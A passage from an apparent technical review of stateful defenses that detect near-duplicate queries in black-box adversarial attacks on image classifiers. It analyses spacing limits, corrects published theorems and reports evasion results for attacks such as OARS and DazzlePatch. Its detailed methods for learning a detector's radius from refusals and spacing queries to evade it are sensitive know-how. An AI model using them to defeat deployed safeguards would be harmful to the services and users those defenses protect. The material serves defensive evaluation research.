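The samples' movement across the boundary is nearly normally distributed, so one can calculate how much a misplaced center worsens the gradient estimate. The last column of the table compares the cosine between the estimated and true gradients with its value when the center is exactly on the boundary.

| Distance of center from boundary, in units of $s/\sqrt d$ | Samples on the other side | Relative cosine |
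|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 16% | 83% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 15% |

At three units, a cloud of 100 samples has an 87 percent chance of containing none on the other side of the boundary, in which case the attacker learns nothing about the direction.

Widening the cloud makes the queries in it harder to detect, but the attacker still has to find the center by binary search, and those queries get closer together however wide the cloud is. In the earlier example, with a detection radius of 0.5 and a starting distance of 10, the answered midpoints narrow the center's location to an interval of 0.63. To tolerate that much error, the cloud would need a radius of $0.63 \times 55 \approx 35$, more than three times the distance to the original. A change that large would shift the typical pixel value by well over half its range.

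Since refusals leave an error of about $r$ in the position of the boundary, the lower limit on the spacing rises from $r$ to $r\sqrt d$:

$$r\sqrt d < s < \ell .$$

No two images can be farther apart than $\sqrt d$, the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. A detection radius of 1 or more therefore leaves no workable spacing. On ImageNet, even the low estimate of Blacklight's radius is 1.3, and the measured radius is 7.2. On CIFAR-10, the smaller radius allows only spacings of about half the maximum distance or more, at which the samples would hardly resemble the original.

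An attacker can sometimes get a usable direction after four halvings, if the misclassified end of the interval happens to lie very close to the boundary. For a cloud with a radius of 2.8, that end would have to be within 0.05 of the boundary, which happens in about 8 percent of rounds when the interval is 0.63 long. The lower limit also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a refusal, but later attacks do use that information.

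Curvature limits a label-based attack more severely too. Take again a boundary that curves like a sphere of radius $R$, and so bends away from the flat surface by $s^2/2R$ at a distance $s$. Once this exceeds the samples' own movement of $s/\sqrt d$, most of them fall on the same side, so $s$ can't be much larger than $2R/\sqrt d$. Mirrored score queries cancel this kind of curvature, but labels don't allow such a correction. Together with the lower limit, this requires

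$$R > \frac{r\,d}{2},$$

or a radius of 768 on CIFAR-10 for $r = 0.5$, when the largest possible distance between two images is 55. The boundary would have to be almost flat. Real boundaries may curve strongly in a few directions and little in the rest, which would relax this requirement.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove a stricter limit for the general case. If the gradient of the function $S$ that defines the boundary changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the average estimate from a cloud of radius $\delta$ around a boundary point $x_t$ satisfies

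$$\cos\angle \ge 1-\frac{9L^2\delta^2 d^2}{8\,\|\nabla S(x_t)\|^2}.$$

For a spherical boundary, $\|\nabla S\|/L$ is the radius $R$, and the theorem guarantees nothing once $\delta$ exceeds $0.94R/d$. On CIFAR-10, the spherical calculation allows a query cloud more than a hundred times wider. The theorem therefore gives a spacing at which queries will certainly guide the attack, but wider clouds may also work.

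One experiment suggests that widely spaced queries can still guide an attack. The target was a handwritten-digit classifier that takes a majority vote over randomly altered copies of each image. The votes fluctuated near the decision boundary and made the binary search for it unreliable, so the search stopped at 1 percent of the distance to the original image, over 200 times more coarsely than by default. If the sampling radius followed the attack's usual rule, it grew to 28 percent of that distance. With 2,000 queries, the attack still reached an $\ell_2$ distance of 3.0 in 93 percent of cases. At that distance, the sampling radius would be 0.84, larger than a detection radius of 0.5. But the binary search would end with queries about 0.03 apart, well within the detection radius, so even this coarse version would lose queries it needs.

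Chen, Jordan and Wainwright note that all decision-based attacks at the time had to query the model near its decision boundary. They suggest that a defender could limit such queries or return an extra "unknown" label for low-confidence inputs. The second idea needs no query buffer, but it withholds answers from honest customers who submit ambiguous pictures.

### The detection radius and the perturbation budget

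Li and colleagues call near-duplicate queries an invariant of black-box attacks. They also make the stronger claim that keeping every query dissimilar from all earlier ones is incompatible with the perturbation budget. If this were right, no spacing between queries could be both wide enough to evade detection and narrow enough to guide the attack.

The fingerprint calculation shows otherwise. A budget of 0.05 allows a change of 12.75 grey levels in every pixel value. With Blacklight's 50-level bins, such a change moves a value into another bin with a probability of $12.75/50$, or about a quarter. A window of 20 values stays intact with probability

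$$0.745^{20}\approx 0.003 .$$

Only eight or nine of the 3,053 windows in a CIFAR-10 image would remain unchanged. A fingerprint of 50 hashes would then share an average of 0.14 hashes with the original's, and Blacklight needs 26 for a match. Blacklight uses longer windows for ImageNet, where probably none of the roughly 150,000 windows in an image would remain unchanged.

This calculation again treats neighboring pixel values as independent. At the opposite extreme, where all the values in a window have the same position within their bins, random changes up or down would leave about half of the windows intact, and the query would be a borderline match. Lee and colleagues found that random noise of 4.0 grey levels was enough to evade Blacklight, so random changes of 12.75 levels should evade it easily. A uniform change in brightness leaves more windows intact because it moves neighboring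 values together.

The same holds for two altered images compared with each other. If an attacker randomly moves every pixel value in each image up or down by 0.05, the two images differ by 25.5 levels in about half of their values. The probability that a value falls in different bins in the two images is again about a quarter. The attacker could therefore send a long series of images that stay within the budget and don't match the original or one another.

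Widening the bins doesn't close the gap. Under the independence assumption, half of the windows survive such a change only if at most 3.4 percent of the values change bins. That would require bins about 375 levels wide, which is more than the 256 levels in the whole brightness scale.

A query can be closer to the original image than any unrelated photograph and still lie outside the detection radius. On CIFAR-10, the perturbation budget allows a distance of 2.8, which is three to five times Blacklight's radius. In 3,072 dimensions, a ball of radius 0.5 has about one part in $10^{2298}$ of the volume of a ball of radius 2.8, so no realistic number of stored queries could cover the space of allowed images.

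Li and colleagues also tested their claim by assuming an attacker who knows everything about Blacklight except its secret salt and makes the smallest changes that keep each query from matching earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, the accumulated changes exceeded the perturbation budget after 23 queries if no two queries could share a single hash, and after 533 if the attacker only had to stay at the matching threshold. Without the defense, the median HopSkipJump attack needed 957 queries and the median ECO attack 760, so 533 is not far short of either. The limit also applies only to a scheme in which changes accumulate. The budget has room for far more queries that don't match, though each must still give the attacker useful information.

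With larger perturbation budgets, some attacks finish before they send any near-duplicates. Li and colleagues ran 20 attacks of each type at each of several budgets on CIFAR-10. At budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, Blacklight flagged every run at least once. At 0.2, it flagged every NES and ECO run but only 40 percent of the Boundary and HopSkipJump runs. Lowering the matching threshold from 25 hashes to 15 raised detection of the Boundary attack to 95 percent but left HopSkipJump at 40 percent. A budget of 0.2 corresponds to a distance of about 11, which an attack can reach by taking a few midpoints between two images, so the runs that escaped needed very little searching.

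### The theorems of Hooda and colleagues

Hooda and colleagues tried to derive the limits of stateful defenses mathematically. They proposed three theorems, two about detection and one about the quality of the attacker's gradient.

**Theorem 3.1** concerns a simplified detector that rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all the rounded values match those of an earlier one. Each natural image comes from a normal distribution around its own point on a grid of whole numbers. It counts as a false positive if it falls outside its own bin. For attack noise with standard deviation $\beta$, the theorem gives

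$$\alpha_{det}\le 1-\bigl(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta)\bigr)^d(1-\alpha_{fp}),$$

where $\alpha_{det}$ is the detection rate, $\alpha_{fp}$ the false-positive rate and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution.

The quantity in large brackets is the probability that noise pushes one particular pixel value out of its bin. Raising it to the power $d$ gives the probability that all values leave their bins. A single one is enough to escape this detector, and the probability of that is

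$$1-\bigl(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1\bigr)^d .$$

The printed term is smaller than the correct one, so the bound remains valid but very loose. With 3,072 pixel values, noise of 0.15 bin widths and no false positives, the corrected formula limits the detection rate to about 7 percent, while the printed formula gives a limit of practically 100 percent. Even when the noise is a hundred bins wide, the printed formula's limit is still more than 99.999 percent.

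The theorem implies that reducing false positives lowers the maximum possible detection rate. Hooda and colleagues conclude that detection itself also falls, but that doesn't follow. In this model, false positives can fall while detection rises. For example, with a single pixel value and noise of 0.2 bin widths, if every natural image sits at the center of its bin, there are no false positives and the detector catches 98.8 percent of attack queries. If natural images vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 bin widths, the false-positive rate rises to about 10 percent and detection falls to about 87 percent, because many images now lie near the edge of a bin.

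**Theorem 3.2** is the more general limit discussed earlier, which has little force unless the noise exceeds the typical distance between natural images. In high dimensions the length of a noise vector hardly varies, so the limit behaves like a cliff. It allows nearly perfect detection as long as

$$\beta\sqrt d < \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha_{fp}},$$

and almost none beyond that point. Here $M$ is the average distance between natural images, and $K_U/K_L$ compares the most and the least that the code stretches distances.

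The theorem also doesn't cover the compact codes that real detectors use. It assumes that the code preserves distances between images up to a constant factor, so different images always get different codes. But across all possible images, any continuous code that reduces 3,072 numbers to 256, as the 2019 encoder does, must give some different images the same code. The distance between those codes is zero, which makes $K_L$ zero and the bound trivial.

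**Theorem 4.1** is the one that bears most directly on wider sampling. It is meant to show that a wider cloud gives the attacker a worse gradient. The attacker draws $k$ noise vectors with standard deviation $\beta$ and stacks them as the rows of a matrix $G$. According to the theorem, for an error $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr\bigl[(1-\epsilon)\|\nabla\|\le\|G\nabla\|\le(1+\epsilon)\|\nabla\|\bigr]\ge 1-2\exp\left(-k-\frac{1+\epsilon}{2\beta^2}\right).$$

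The theorem seems to be false as printed. For $k=100$, $\beta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, each entry of $G\nabla$ has a typical size of $0.01\|\nabla\|$, so the whole vector has a length of about $0.1\|\nabla\|$. That length almost never lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times $\|\nabla\|$, although by the theorem it almost certainly should.

The error has two sources. The proof bounds the probability that the vector is too long, then doubles it as if being too short were equally unlikely. The formula also omits the division by $\beta$ that every finite-difference estimate includes. Dividing by $\beta\sqrt k$ brings the length close to $\|\nabla\|$, with a typical error of about 7 percent for $k=100$, regardless of $\beta$.

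A corrected theorem would not show that wider sampling hurts, because the expression $G\nabla$ treats the loss as linear, which makes the sampling radius cancel. Any harm has to come from curvature, which the theorem leaves out. The theorem also compares only lengths, and a vector of the right length can still point in the wrong direction.

### How wider sampling affected detection and loss

The experiments by Hooda and colleagues don't depend on these proofs. As described earlier, they found in measurements on up to a million images that wider noise makes attack queries harder to detect at a given false-positive rate. They then estimated gradients with different noise levels and recorded how much the loss rose when they followed each one. Wider noise gave a smaller increase, which supports the claim that useful spacing has an upper limit.

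Spreading queries more widely may still help the attacker, even if it gives a worse direction. If a defense refuses 98 percent of a tight cloud of queries, an attacker who could use every remaining answer would make about $\sqrt{0.02}$, or 14 percent, of the normal progress per step. A wide cloud that escapes detection does better if its direction gives more than 14 percent of normal progress. The advantage of wide sampling is larger for mirrored pairs, because refusals damage them more. Testing this would require running whole attacks at each radius and counting how many finish within the query budget.

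Hooda and colleagues also added noise of 0.01 to ImageNet photographs and measured how much Blacklight's and PIHA's codes changed relative to the pixels. This ratio varied more for PIHA over 10,000 pairs of images. They took this as a sign that PIHA has a larger $K_U/K_L$ and so might detect attacks better, and PIHA did detect more attack queries. But a larger $K_U/K_L$ only weakens the theoretical limit, so it can't explain why one detector performs better than another.

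### Early tests with altered queries

Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran the earliest of these tests of wider spacing in 2019, using label-only NES on CIFAR-10. In this attack, the radius $\sigma$ sets how far away the attacker places test points. The attacker then estimates a score at each point from the labels of several queries scattered around it, and a second radius, $\mu$, sets how widely those queries scatter.

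Raising $\mu$ from 0.001 to 0.064 increased the average distance from an image to its 50 nearest samples from 0.032 to 2.32. The attack was reportedly reasonably successful over this whole range, with a limit of 5 million queries. In a related comparison, altered copies of the image replaced the scattered queries, with each alteration scaled to the same average distance of 2.32. The table gives success rates for 50 and for 2 labels per score, with average query counts for the successful runs.

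| Alteration | 50 labels: success | Queries | 2 labels: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 15% | 454,000 | 1% | 15,700 |
| Shift | 28% | 294,000 | 4% | 6,710 |
| Rotation | 50% | 295,000 | 7% | 10,200 |
| Crop and resize | 43% | 250,000 | 7% | 6,130 |
| Scaling of pixel values | 83% | 337,000 | 27% | 12,600 |

With 50 labels per score, the average successful run took well over 100,000 queries. Using only two labels brought the average below 100,000, but most runs failed. Brightness changes did best, succeeding in 55 percent of runs after 13,500 queries on average, while Gaussian noise never succeeded. A plausible reason is that classifiers learn to give the same label to brighter and darker versions of a picture.

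The poor result for uniform noise is weak evidence about a wider gradient estimate, because $\mu$ is not the radius that the attacker's formula divides by. Moving a test point by $\sigma = 0.001$ in each pixel value hardly affects the labels collected from a cloud with a typical noise of 0.037. Even at the boundary, the share of one label changes by only about one percentage point, while the random error in a sample of 50 labels is about seven percentage points. Widening $\mu$ therefore makes the difference that the attacker is trying to measure too small to detect against the random error.

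None of these alterations reached the pixel threshold of 5.07 either, and the detector flagged about one query in 51, its maximum rate. In a second series, the researchers raised $\sigma$ to 0.01 and the average alteration to 5.10. Attacks that changed brightness, pixel scale or contrast succeeded in 37 to 43 percent of runs and averaged 19,100 to 25,700 queries. The most effective attack used a neural network trained to alter images heavily without changing their labels. It succeeded in 76 percent of runs after 13,400 queries and set off 97 detections, or one per 138 queries. In these runs, wider spacing reduced detections without preventing success, though the attacker would still have lost 97 accounts.

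The Boundary attack was less flexible. When Chen, Carlini and Wagner made its steps large enough to avoid detection by the encoder, it no longer converged. With brightness changes, it succeeded in only 2 percent of runs, because the altered answers distorted its estimate of the boundary's shape and caused it to shorten its steps too much. With the trained network, it succeeded in 61 percent of runs.

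They also tried using distant queries without estimating a gradient. They queried the original model at 8,192 widely scattered points around an image, trained a small substitute model on the labels it returned, and attacked the substitute. The resulting images fooled the original model in 14 percent of untargeted runs, with 82 detections on average. The targeted version failed because too few of the random points belonged to the target class.

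### Why added noise doesn't test wider sampling

Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every attack query on CIFAR-10 and ran each attack 20 times per setting. The table gives the success rates, with noise on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, scores | 85% | 80% | 60% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 25% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% |
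| Boundary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 85% | 45% | 0% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0% |

At first sight, this looks like strong evidence for the premise, since noise large enough to hide the queries also ruins the search. But the attacker's formula leaves the added noise out. NES still treats the two queries of a pair as $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, although the model has answered for $x+\sigma u+\eta_1$ and $x-\sigma u+\eta_2$. In a linear region, the measured slope becomes

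$$g\cdot u+\frac{g\cdot(\eta_1-\eta_2)}{2\sigma}.$$

The second term only adds error. If the added noise has standard deviation $\tau$, the attacker needs about $1+\tau^2/2\sigma^2$ times as many queries to get an equally good direction. With $\sigma=0.001$, that is 1.5 times as many for noise of 0.001, 13.5 times for 0.005 and 51 times for 0.01. Score-based NES normally took a median of 1,961 queries, so it would need about 2,900, 26,000 and 100,000 at these noise levels. The measured success rates fall over the same range, somewhat faster than the calculation predicts.

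HopSkipJump is far more sensitive to added noise because its samples are so close together. At a distance of 10 from the original, a sample typically moves only 0.00006 across the boundary. Added noise of 0.0005 moves it more than eight times as far and raises the number of queries needed from 957 to roughly 70,000. In the tests, the success rate dropped from 95 to 20 percent at this noise level.

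An attacker who actually widens the search uses the noise itself as the probe, multiplying a known vector $u$ by a larger $\sigma$ and dividing the model's response by the same $\sigma$. In a linear region, sampling with $\sigma=0.01$ then needs no extra queries, whereas adding unrecorded noise of the same size needs 51 times as many. These results therefore show how many extra queries it takes to disguise a tight search, but they don't show how well a wide search would work.

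But they don't explain ECO's collapse. ECO changes blocks of pixels by up to 25 grey levels, so noise of an eighth of a level should hardly affect it.

Li and colleagues report that Blacklight detected every successful attack at every noise level. In these runs it evidently flagged queries without refusing them, because the same attacks never succeeded when it refused flagged queries. An attack counts as detected if Blacklight flags at least one of its queries, so catching only 1 percent of queries would almost certainly be enough to detect a run of 2,000. The same definition applies to their tests with shifted, rotated and zoomed images. Both versions of NES succeeded in all 20 runs with shifted queries, and Blacklight flagged each run at least once.

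Finally, they increased the attacks' learning rate, which they describe as controlling the distance between neighboring queries in a gradient estimate. They raised it more than a thousandfold for NES, until the attack stopped succeeding, and up to a millionfold for HopSkipJump, where success fell to 15 percent. Blacklight detected every attack. In NES, however, the learning rate normally sets the step length, while a separate setting controls the sampling radius. If the radius had grown a thousandfold, the queries would have been little more than random noise, with hardly any matching hashes. The constant detection makes sense only if the queries within each estimate stayed close together while the steps grew. A direct test of the premise would have to widen the radius in the attacker's formula while the defender refuses flagged queries, and none of these early experiments clearly did both.

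## How much slowing remains when the attacker adapts

Feng and colleagues ran such a test in 2023. Their attackers could space their queries more widely and adjust the calculation to match, while the defender kept refusing near-duplicates. The results bear on two assumptions behind the case for stateful defenses: that a flagged query gives the attacker nothing usable, and that more widely spaced queries cannot replace close ones within the query budget.

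### What a refusal reveals

An attacker who can see refusals learns that a refused query lay within the detection radius of a stored one and that an answered query lay outside it. Since the attacker knows how far apart the queries were, it can use these results to work out what spacing avoids detection.

The attacker wants the smallest spacing between queries that avoids detection, because estimated directions get less accurate as the spacing grows. An attacker who had to guess the detection radius would lose queries if the guess was too small, or accuracy if it was too large.

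Blacklight's secret salt doesn't prevent this, because the attacker only has to observe which distances pass. The attacker also doesn't need to know which detector the defender uses. Feng and colleagues assumed an attacker who doesn't even know whether there is a defense. Their method, Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), uses the defender as an oracle whose refusals show which queries pass.

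For comparison, they also tested an older disguise that ignores refusals, in which the attacker randomly rotates, shifts and zooms each query. With this disguise, every attack except Square succeeded in less than 5 percent of runs against Blacklight, PIHA and the malware detector IIoT-SDA. Square succeeded in up to 35 percent of runs on images, but those runs took only about two queries, so they involved hardly any search.

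### Six attacks against Blacklight and PIHA

The experiments covered six attacks (NES, Square, HopSkipJump, QEBA, SurFree and Boundary) and four defenses (Blacklight, PIHA, IIoT-SDA and the 2019 detector). They used data from CIFAR-10, ImageNet, CelebA-HQ and a set of industrial malware. Each setting used 100 inputs and a limit of 100,000 queries. The defenses stayed active throughout, and the query counts include the queries attackers used to find the right spacing.

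The table gives the results for OARS against Blacklight, with average query counts for the successful runs.

| Attack | Model output used | CIFAR-10: success | Queries | ImageNet: success | Queries | CelebA-HQ: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | scores | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 | 100% | 7,719 |
| Square | scores | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 | 96% | 211 |
| HopSkipJump | labels | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 | 77% | 31,512 |
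| QEBA | labels | 98% | 1,294 | 50% | 37,924 | 93% | 8,931 |
| SurFree | labels | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 | 98% | 167 |
| Boundary | labels | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 | 73% | 1,974 |

All six attacks had failed in every run in their standard form, which stops at the first refusal. Feng and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 tests with 1,000 images, and each success rate stayed within four percentage points of the first result.

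The effect of spacing is clearest with NES. At its default spacing, the attack failed against Blacklight even when the attacker replaced refused queries with new ones, but with wider spacing it succeeded in 99 percent of runs on CIFAR-10. Those successful runs took about 1.7 times as many queries as the roughly 900 needed against an undefended model.

On ImageNet, NES barely slowed down. Its successful runs averaged 10,551 queries, compared with the median of 10,213 that Li and colleagues had measured without a defense. The comparison is rough because it sets an average against a median from a different set of images, but the result fits the earlier calculation that a score-based attack can sample more widely without needing extra queries.

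SurFree gained much less from adapting. On CIFAR-10, its success rate against Blacklight was 79 percent when it just replaced refused queries. Adjusting the spacing as well raised this to 81 percent but increased the average number of queries from 48 to 145. Against PIHA, its success rate fell from 74 to 67 percent. SurFree's default moves are already large, so finding out how large they need to be doesn't help an attacker much.

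PIHA did no better than Blacklight overall. The adaptive attacks succeeded in 67 to 99 percent of runs on CIFAR-10, and on the larger images all except Boundary succeeded in at least 87 percent.

The method also worked on data other than photographs. Attacks on IIoT-SDA change a grid of numbers derived from a program's code. The method raised the success rates of HopSkipJump and QEBA from 0 to 100 percent and that of NES from 10 to 97 percent, though Boundary reached only 30 percent. A changed grid, however, may not correspond to a program that still runs.

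In a smaller test, Feng and colleagues used Blacklight to defend a film-review classifier. It stopped a standard attack that replaces words with synonyms and had succeeded every time without a defense. An adaptive attack succeeded 78 percent of the time but changed a fifth of the words on average, which a reader would probably notice.

### Why attackers who see only labels pay more

Against Blacklight, HopSkipJump succeeded less often than NES on all three image datasets. The gap was widest on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump succeeded in half of its runs and NES in all of them. Li and colleagues found that without a defense, HopSkipJump's median query count on ImageNet was 1.2 times that of NES, but against Blacklight and PIHA, its successful runs on ImageNet and CelebA-HQ took 2.6 to 4.3 times as many queries as those of NES.

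The stricter spacing condition for decision-based attacks predicts such a gap, because an attacker who sees only labels cannot locate the decision boundary precisely when the defense refuses queries.

However, HopSkipJump did much better than that condition suggests. With the radius that Lee and colleagues measured for ImageNet, the calculation leaves a label-based attacker no workable spacing, yet half of the runs succeeded. One possible reason is that the calculation describes a typical round of the search, while an attacker with 100,000 queries can continue through many rounds that yield nothing. The perturbation budget on ImageNet is also large, at an $\ell_2$ distance of about 19, nearly three times the measured radius, so a few good rounds may be enough. Feng and colleagues report success rates but not how accurate the estimated directions were, so their results can't show whether this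 explanation is right.

Image size alone doesn't explain the failures on ImageNet. The CelebA-HQ images were slightly larger, and HopSkipJump succeeded on 77 percent of them. Against PIHA, it succeeded in 91 percent of runs on ImageNet, after about 30,000 queries.

QEBA's noise has fewer dimensions than HopSkipJump's, so it should tolerate a less precisely located boundary. The evidence for this is mixed. On CelebA-HQ, QEBA needed fewer than a third as many queries as HopSkipJump against Blacklight, but on ImageNet it needed more queries for the same success rate.

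### Changing the defense's settings

A defender can respond by widening the detection radius. Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's distance threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, which lowered the number of matching hashes needed to flag a query from about 25 out of 50 to about 15. On roughly a million small images, the false-positive rate rose from 0.2 to 0.9 percent. At those rates, a service that receives ten million honest queries a day would wrongly flag 90,000 of them instead of 20,000.

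Even at this threshold, every attack succeeded in more than 63 percent of runs. The attackers found the new radius the same way they had found the old one and spaced their queries farther apart. Hooda and colleagues described this trade-off between detection and false positives, and here the defense wrongly flagged honest customers well before the attacks stopped working.

The researchers then changed the width of Blacklight's brightness bins and the length of its windows, adjusting the threshold each time to keep false positives at 0.2 percent. In all four variants, every attack succeeded at least 80 percent of the time, and the best attack at least 99 percent. This is perhaps because tightening the threshold to protect honest customers removes much of the gain from a setting that widens the radius.

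Replacing Blacklight's own fingerprint with either of two widely used perceptual hashes didn't help either. Adaptive NES succeeded in 99 percent of runs against PHash and 96 percent against Facebook's PDQ.

Finally, they combined Blacklight and PIHA, so that attackers had to get past both on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Blacklight alone | PIHA alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 83% | 81% |
| Square | 93% | 99% | 95% |
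| HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 67% |
| QEBA | 98% | 95% | 91% |
| SurFree | 81% | 67% | 63% |
| Boundary | 98% | 90% | 89% |

For most attacks, the two defenses together were only slightly harder to beat than the stronger one alone. Queries spaced far enough apart to pass the stricter test will often pass the other too, so attackers can treat the pair as a single detector with a somewhat larger radius. Combining the defenses also exposes honest customers to the false positives of both.

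### Hiding the refusal

If refusals reveal the detection radius, the defender could try to hide the refusals. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) tested a defender who answers each flagged query with the model's second most likely class, so the attacker gets an ordinary-looking label with no sign that the query was flagged.

The researchers ran two decision-based attacks on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump and BAGS. BAGS is a random search in which every query is a candidate for the final image. Each attack had to produce a chosen target label within 5,000 queries, at an $\ell_2$ distance of at most 3 from the original image. In the trained versions, a reinforcement-learning program trained against the defended model adjusted the attack's settings. To run OARS without visible refusals, they had it treat every label other than the target as a refusal.

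| Defense and attacker | HopSkipJump | BAGS |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, default attack | 100% | 5% |
| No defense, trained attack | 100% | 100% |
| Blacklight with false answers, default attack | 15% | 0% |
| Blacklight with false answers, OARS | 50% | 1% |
| Blacklight with false answers, trained attack | 78% | 98% |

OARS became less reliable, as expected, because it depends on telling refusals from answers. Feng and colleagues had measured an 82 percent success rate for HopSkipJump when refusals were visible, though with a larger query budget. The trained attacks still overcame Blacklight. False answers spoil the search, so the attacker can tell which settings work from the outcome of each practice run, without knowing which answers were false.

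This practice also takes queries, which the 5,000-query budget doesn't include. An attacker would have to spread that cost over many images.

False answers limited how close the attacks could get to the original. After 5,000 queries, trained HopSkipJump's average distance from the original was 0.39 without a defense and 2.44 against Blacklight. Both averages are within the limit of 3, but Blacklight would have looked much stronger with a limit of 1. The reported slowing therefore depends heavily on how visible a change the attacker can accept.

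The results also varied between datasets. On handwritten digits, Blacklight with false answers held the trained HopSkipJump attack to 52 percent, down from 74 percent without a defense, and the trained BAGS attack to 17 percent, down from 78 percent.

Tsingenopoulos and colleagues also built an adaptive defense, which compares queries using a learned encoder while a trained program keeps adjusting the detection radius. When attacker and defender trained against each other, the attacker's highest success rate on CIFAR-10 was 23 percent with HopSkipJump and 5 percent with BAGS. But OARS with HopSkipJump succeeded in 50 percent of runs when the defense had trained on a different attack, and in 5 percent after the defense had retrained against OARS.

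The model's accuracy on honest queries stayed between 91.4 and 91.7 percent. But these queries were separate pictures from the dataset with a little noise added, so the result may not hold for camera stills or repeated uploads. The attacks were also all targeted, so the tests don't cover untargeted attacks, where a false answer can give the attacker an adversarial example without further effort.

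Attackers can also use published details of the defense. Lee and colleagues describe an attack that exploits the gap between the similarity Blacklight is meant to measure and the approximation it uses to reduce computation. Knowing how the test works lets the attacker evade detection with far fewer probing queries than OARS needs.

Some attackers may be able to find a promising search direction without using queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose the starting direction using general knowledge about which image patterns classifiers are sensitive to. They designed the attack for query budgets too small for most others, even below 100, and report that Blacklight detected none of it. A good starting direction shortens the search, and a short search made of large changes may finish before it produces a near-duplicate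 query.

### Tests of newer detectors in 2026

After 2023, several groups published detectors that reportedly reduced the success of OARS to zero. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026) tested three of them in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*. AdvQDet compares single queries, while GWAD and Query Provenance Analysis (QPA) analyze a whole run of queries together. The attacker could see the model's scores in all these tests.

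OARS mostly failed against the stronger detectors. In a supplement, Ali and colleagues report that its version of Square never succeeded against AdvQDet on 200 ImageNet photographs, even after four restarts. Against QPA, it succeeded in 4 percent of runs, or 7 percent after four restarts. The limit of 700 queries per run should have been enough, since the same attack needed about 200 against Blacklight.

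AdvQDet flagged 99.6 percent of those queries, all but the first three. OARS depends on finding a spacing between queries that avoids detection, and none of the changes it could make produced one.

An unmodified Square attack defeated GWAD, which looks for the typical pattern in the differences between consecutive queries. With 8,000 queries on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Square succeeded on more than 99 percent at a perturbation budget of 0.05, and GWAD flagged less than 1 percent of the queries. Most of the resulting adversarial images exceeded the limit that GWAD's designers had set for a successful attack, a change of 10 percent of the original image vector's length. At a budget of 0.01, Square still succeeded on 64 percent of the images, and nearly all of those met the limit.

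Against QPA, the standard Square attack succeeded on 32.5 percent of the images with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, but on only 1 percent with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.5 and 1.0. Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to the norm, but if the $\ell_2$ budgets are plain distances on pixel values from 0 to 1, they are also about 20 to 40 times smaller than the largest $\ell_2$ change that the $\ell_\infty$ budget allows. A version of Square that changes many patches at once succeeded on 59.5 percent of the images in a single run.

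DazzlePatch is a new attack designed for AdvQDet. Only the final image has to lie within the perturbation budget, so between queries the attacker varies parts of the image that the search doesn't need. AdvQDet's encoder therefore receives images that differ in content. AdvQDet flagged about 41 percent of these queries in the first run.

Ali and colleagues restarted each attack up to 21 times, assuming the defender empties the buffer between runs, and raised the perturbation budget when progress stalled. In the last column, the defender also randomly crops each image before processing it.

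| Total runs | Perturbation budget | Many-patch Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch, random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14.0% | 21.0% | 11.0% |
| 5 | 0.05 | 23.0% | 34.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39.0% | 21.5% |
| 16 | 0.07 | 31.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49.0% | 75.5% | 49.0% |

The highest success rate, 75.5 percent, combines 22 runs with a budget almost twice that of AdvQDet's original evaluation. At the original budget, DazzlePatch reached 39 percent, with most of the successes in the early runs. The first run succeeded on 42 of the 200 images, and the tenth added one more.

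Square's successes are weak evidence of whether AdvQDet can stop a search. The detector flagged 99.7 percent of the queries, so the attacker got about two answers in a run of 700. Each restart therefore gave the attacker a couple of new guesses, some of which happened to fool the classifier.

DazzlePatch carried out a real search, but the model's answers were less useful than in an ordinary attack because they applied to a picture whose surroundings kept changing. Some perturbations that work under those conditions fail on the original photograph. Without a phase that makes the wrong answer more secure, success in one run fell from 21 to 13.5 percent. Attackers can therefore still space their queries far enough apart to get some use from them under AdvQDet, but they learn much less than they do under Blacklight.

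The drawback is that AdvQDet produces false positives. Ali and colleagues measured how often a picture matched one from a different class. With a similarity threshold of 0.90, this happened to 91 percent of pictures of a 30 km/h speed-limit sign and 16 percent of pictures of stop signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lowered these rates to 32 and 0.5 percent. Among ImageNet photographs, the rate at 0.90 was 58 percent for great white sharks and 6 percent for lemons.

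These false positives can do more damage when the defense returns an old answer than when it refuses the query. For a flagged query, AdvQDet returns its stored answer for the most similar earlier image. An attacker learns nothing new about the model from this, but a driver-assistance system that submitted an image of one speed-limit sign might receive the label of another.

### A standard for evaluation

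Ali and colleagues propose that anyone claiming a robust stateful defense should measure false positives, test attacks under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, restart attacks with new random choices, try several realistic perturbation budgets, and design an adaptive attack against the specific detector.

Their own results support most of this list. AdvQDet would have looked unbeatable if it had been tested only against OARS, and DazzlePatch's success at the original budget would have been roughly half as high with a single run. The list could go further on false positives, since matches between images of different classes don't cover the near-identical pictures that honest customers send. It also omits tests in which attackers see only labels, where the slowing has so far been greatest.

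### The cost of adapting

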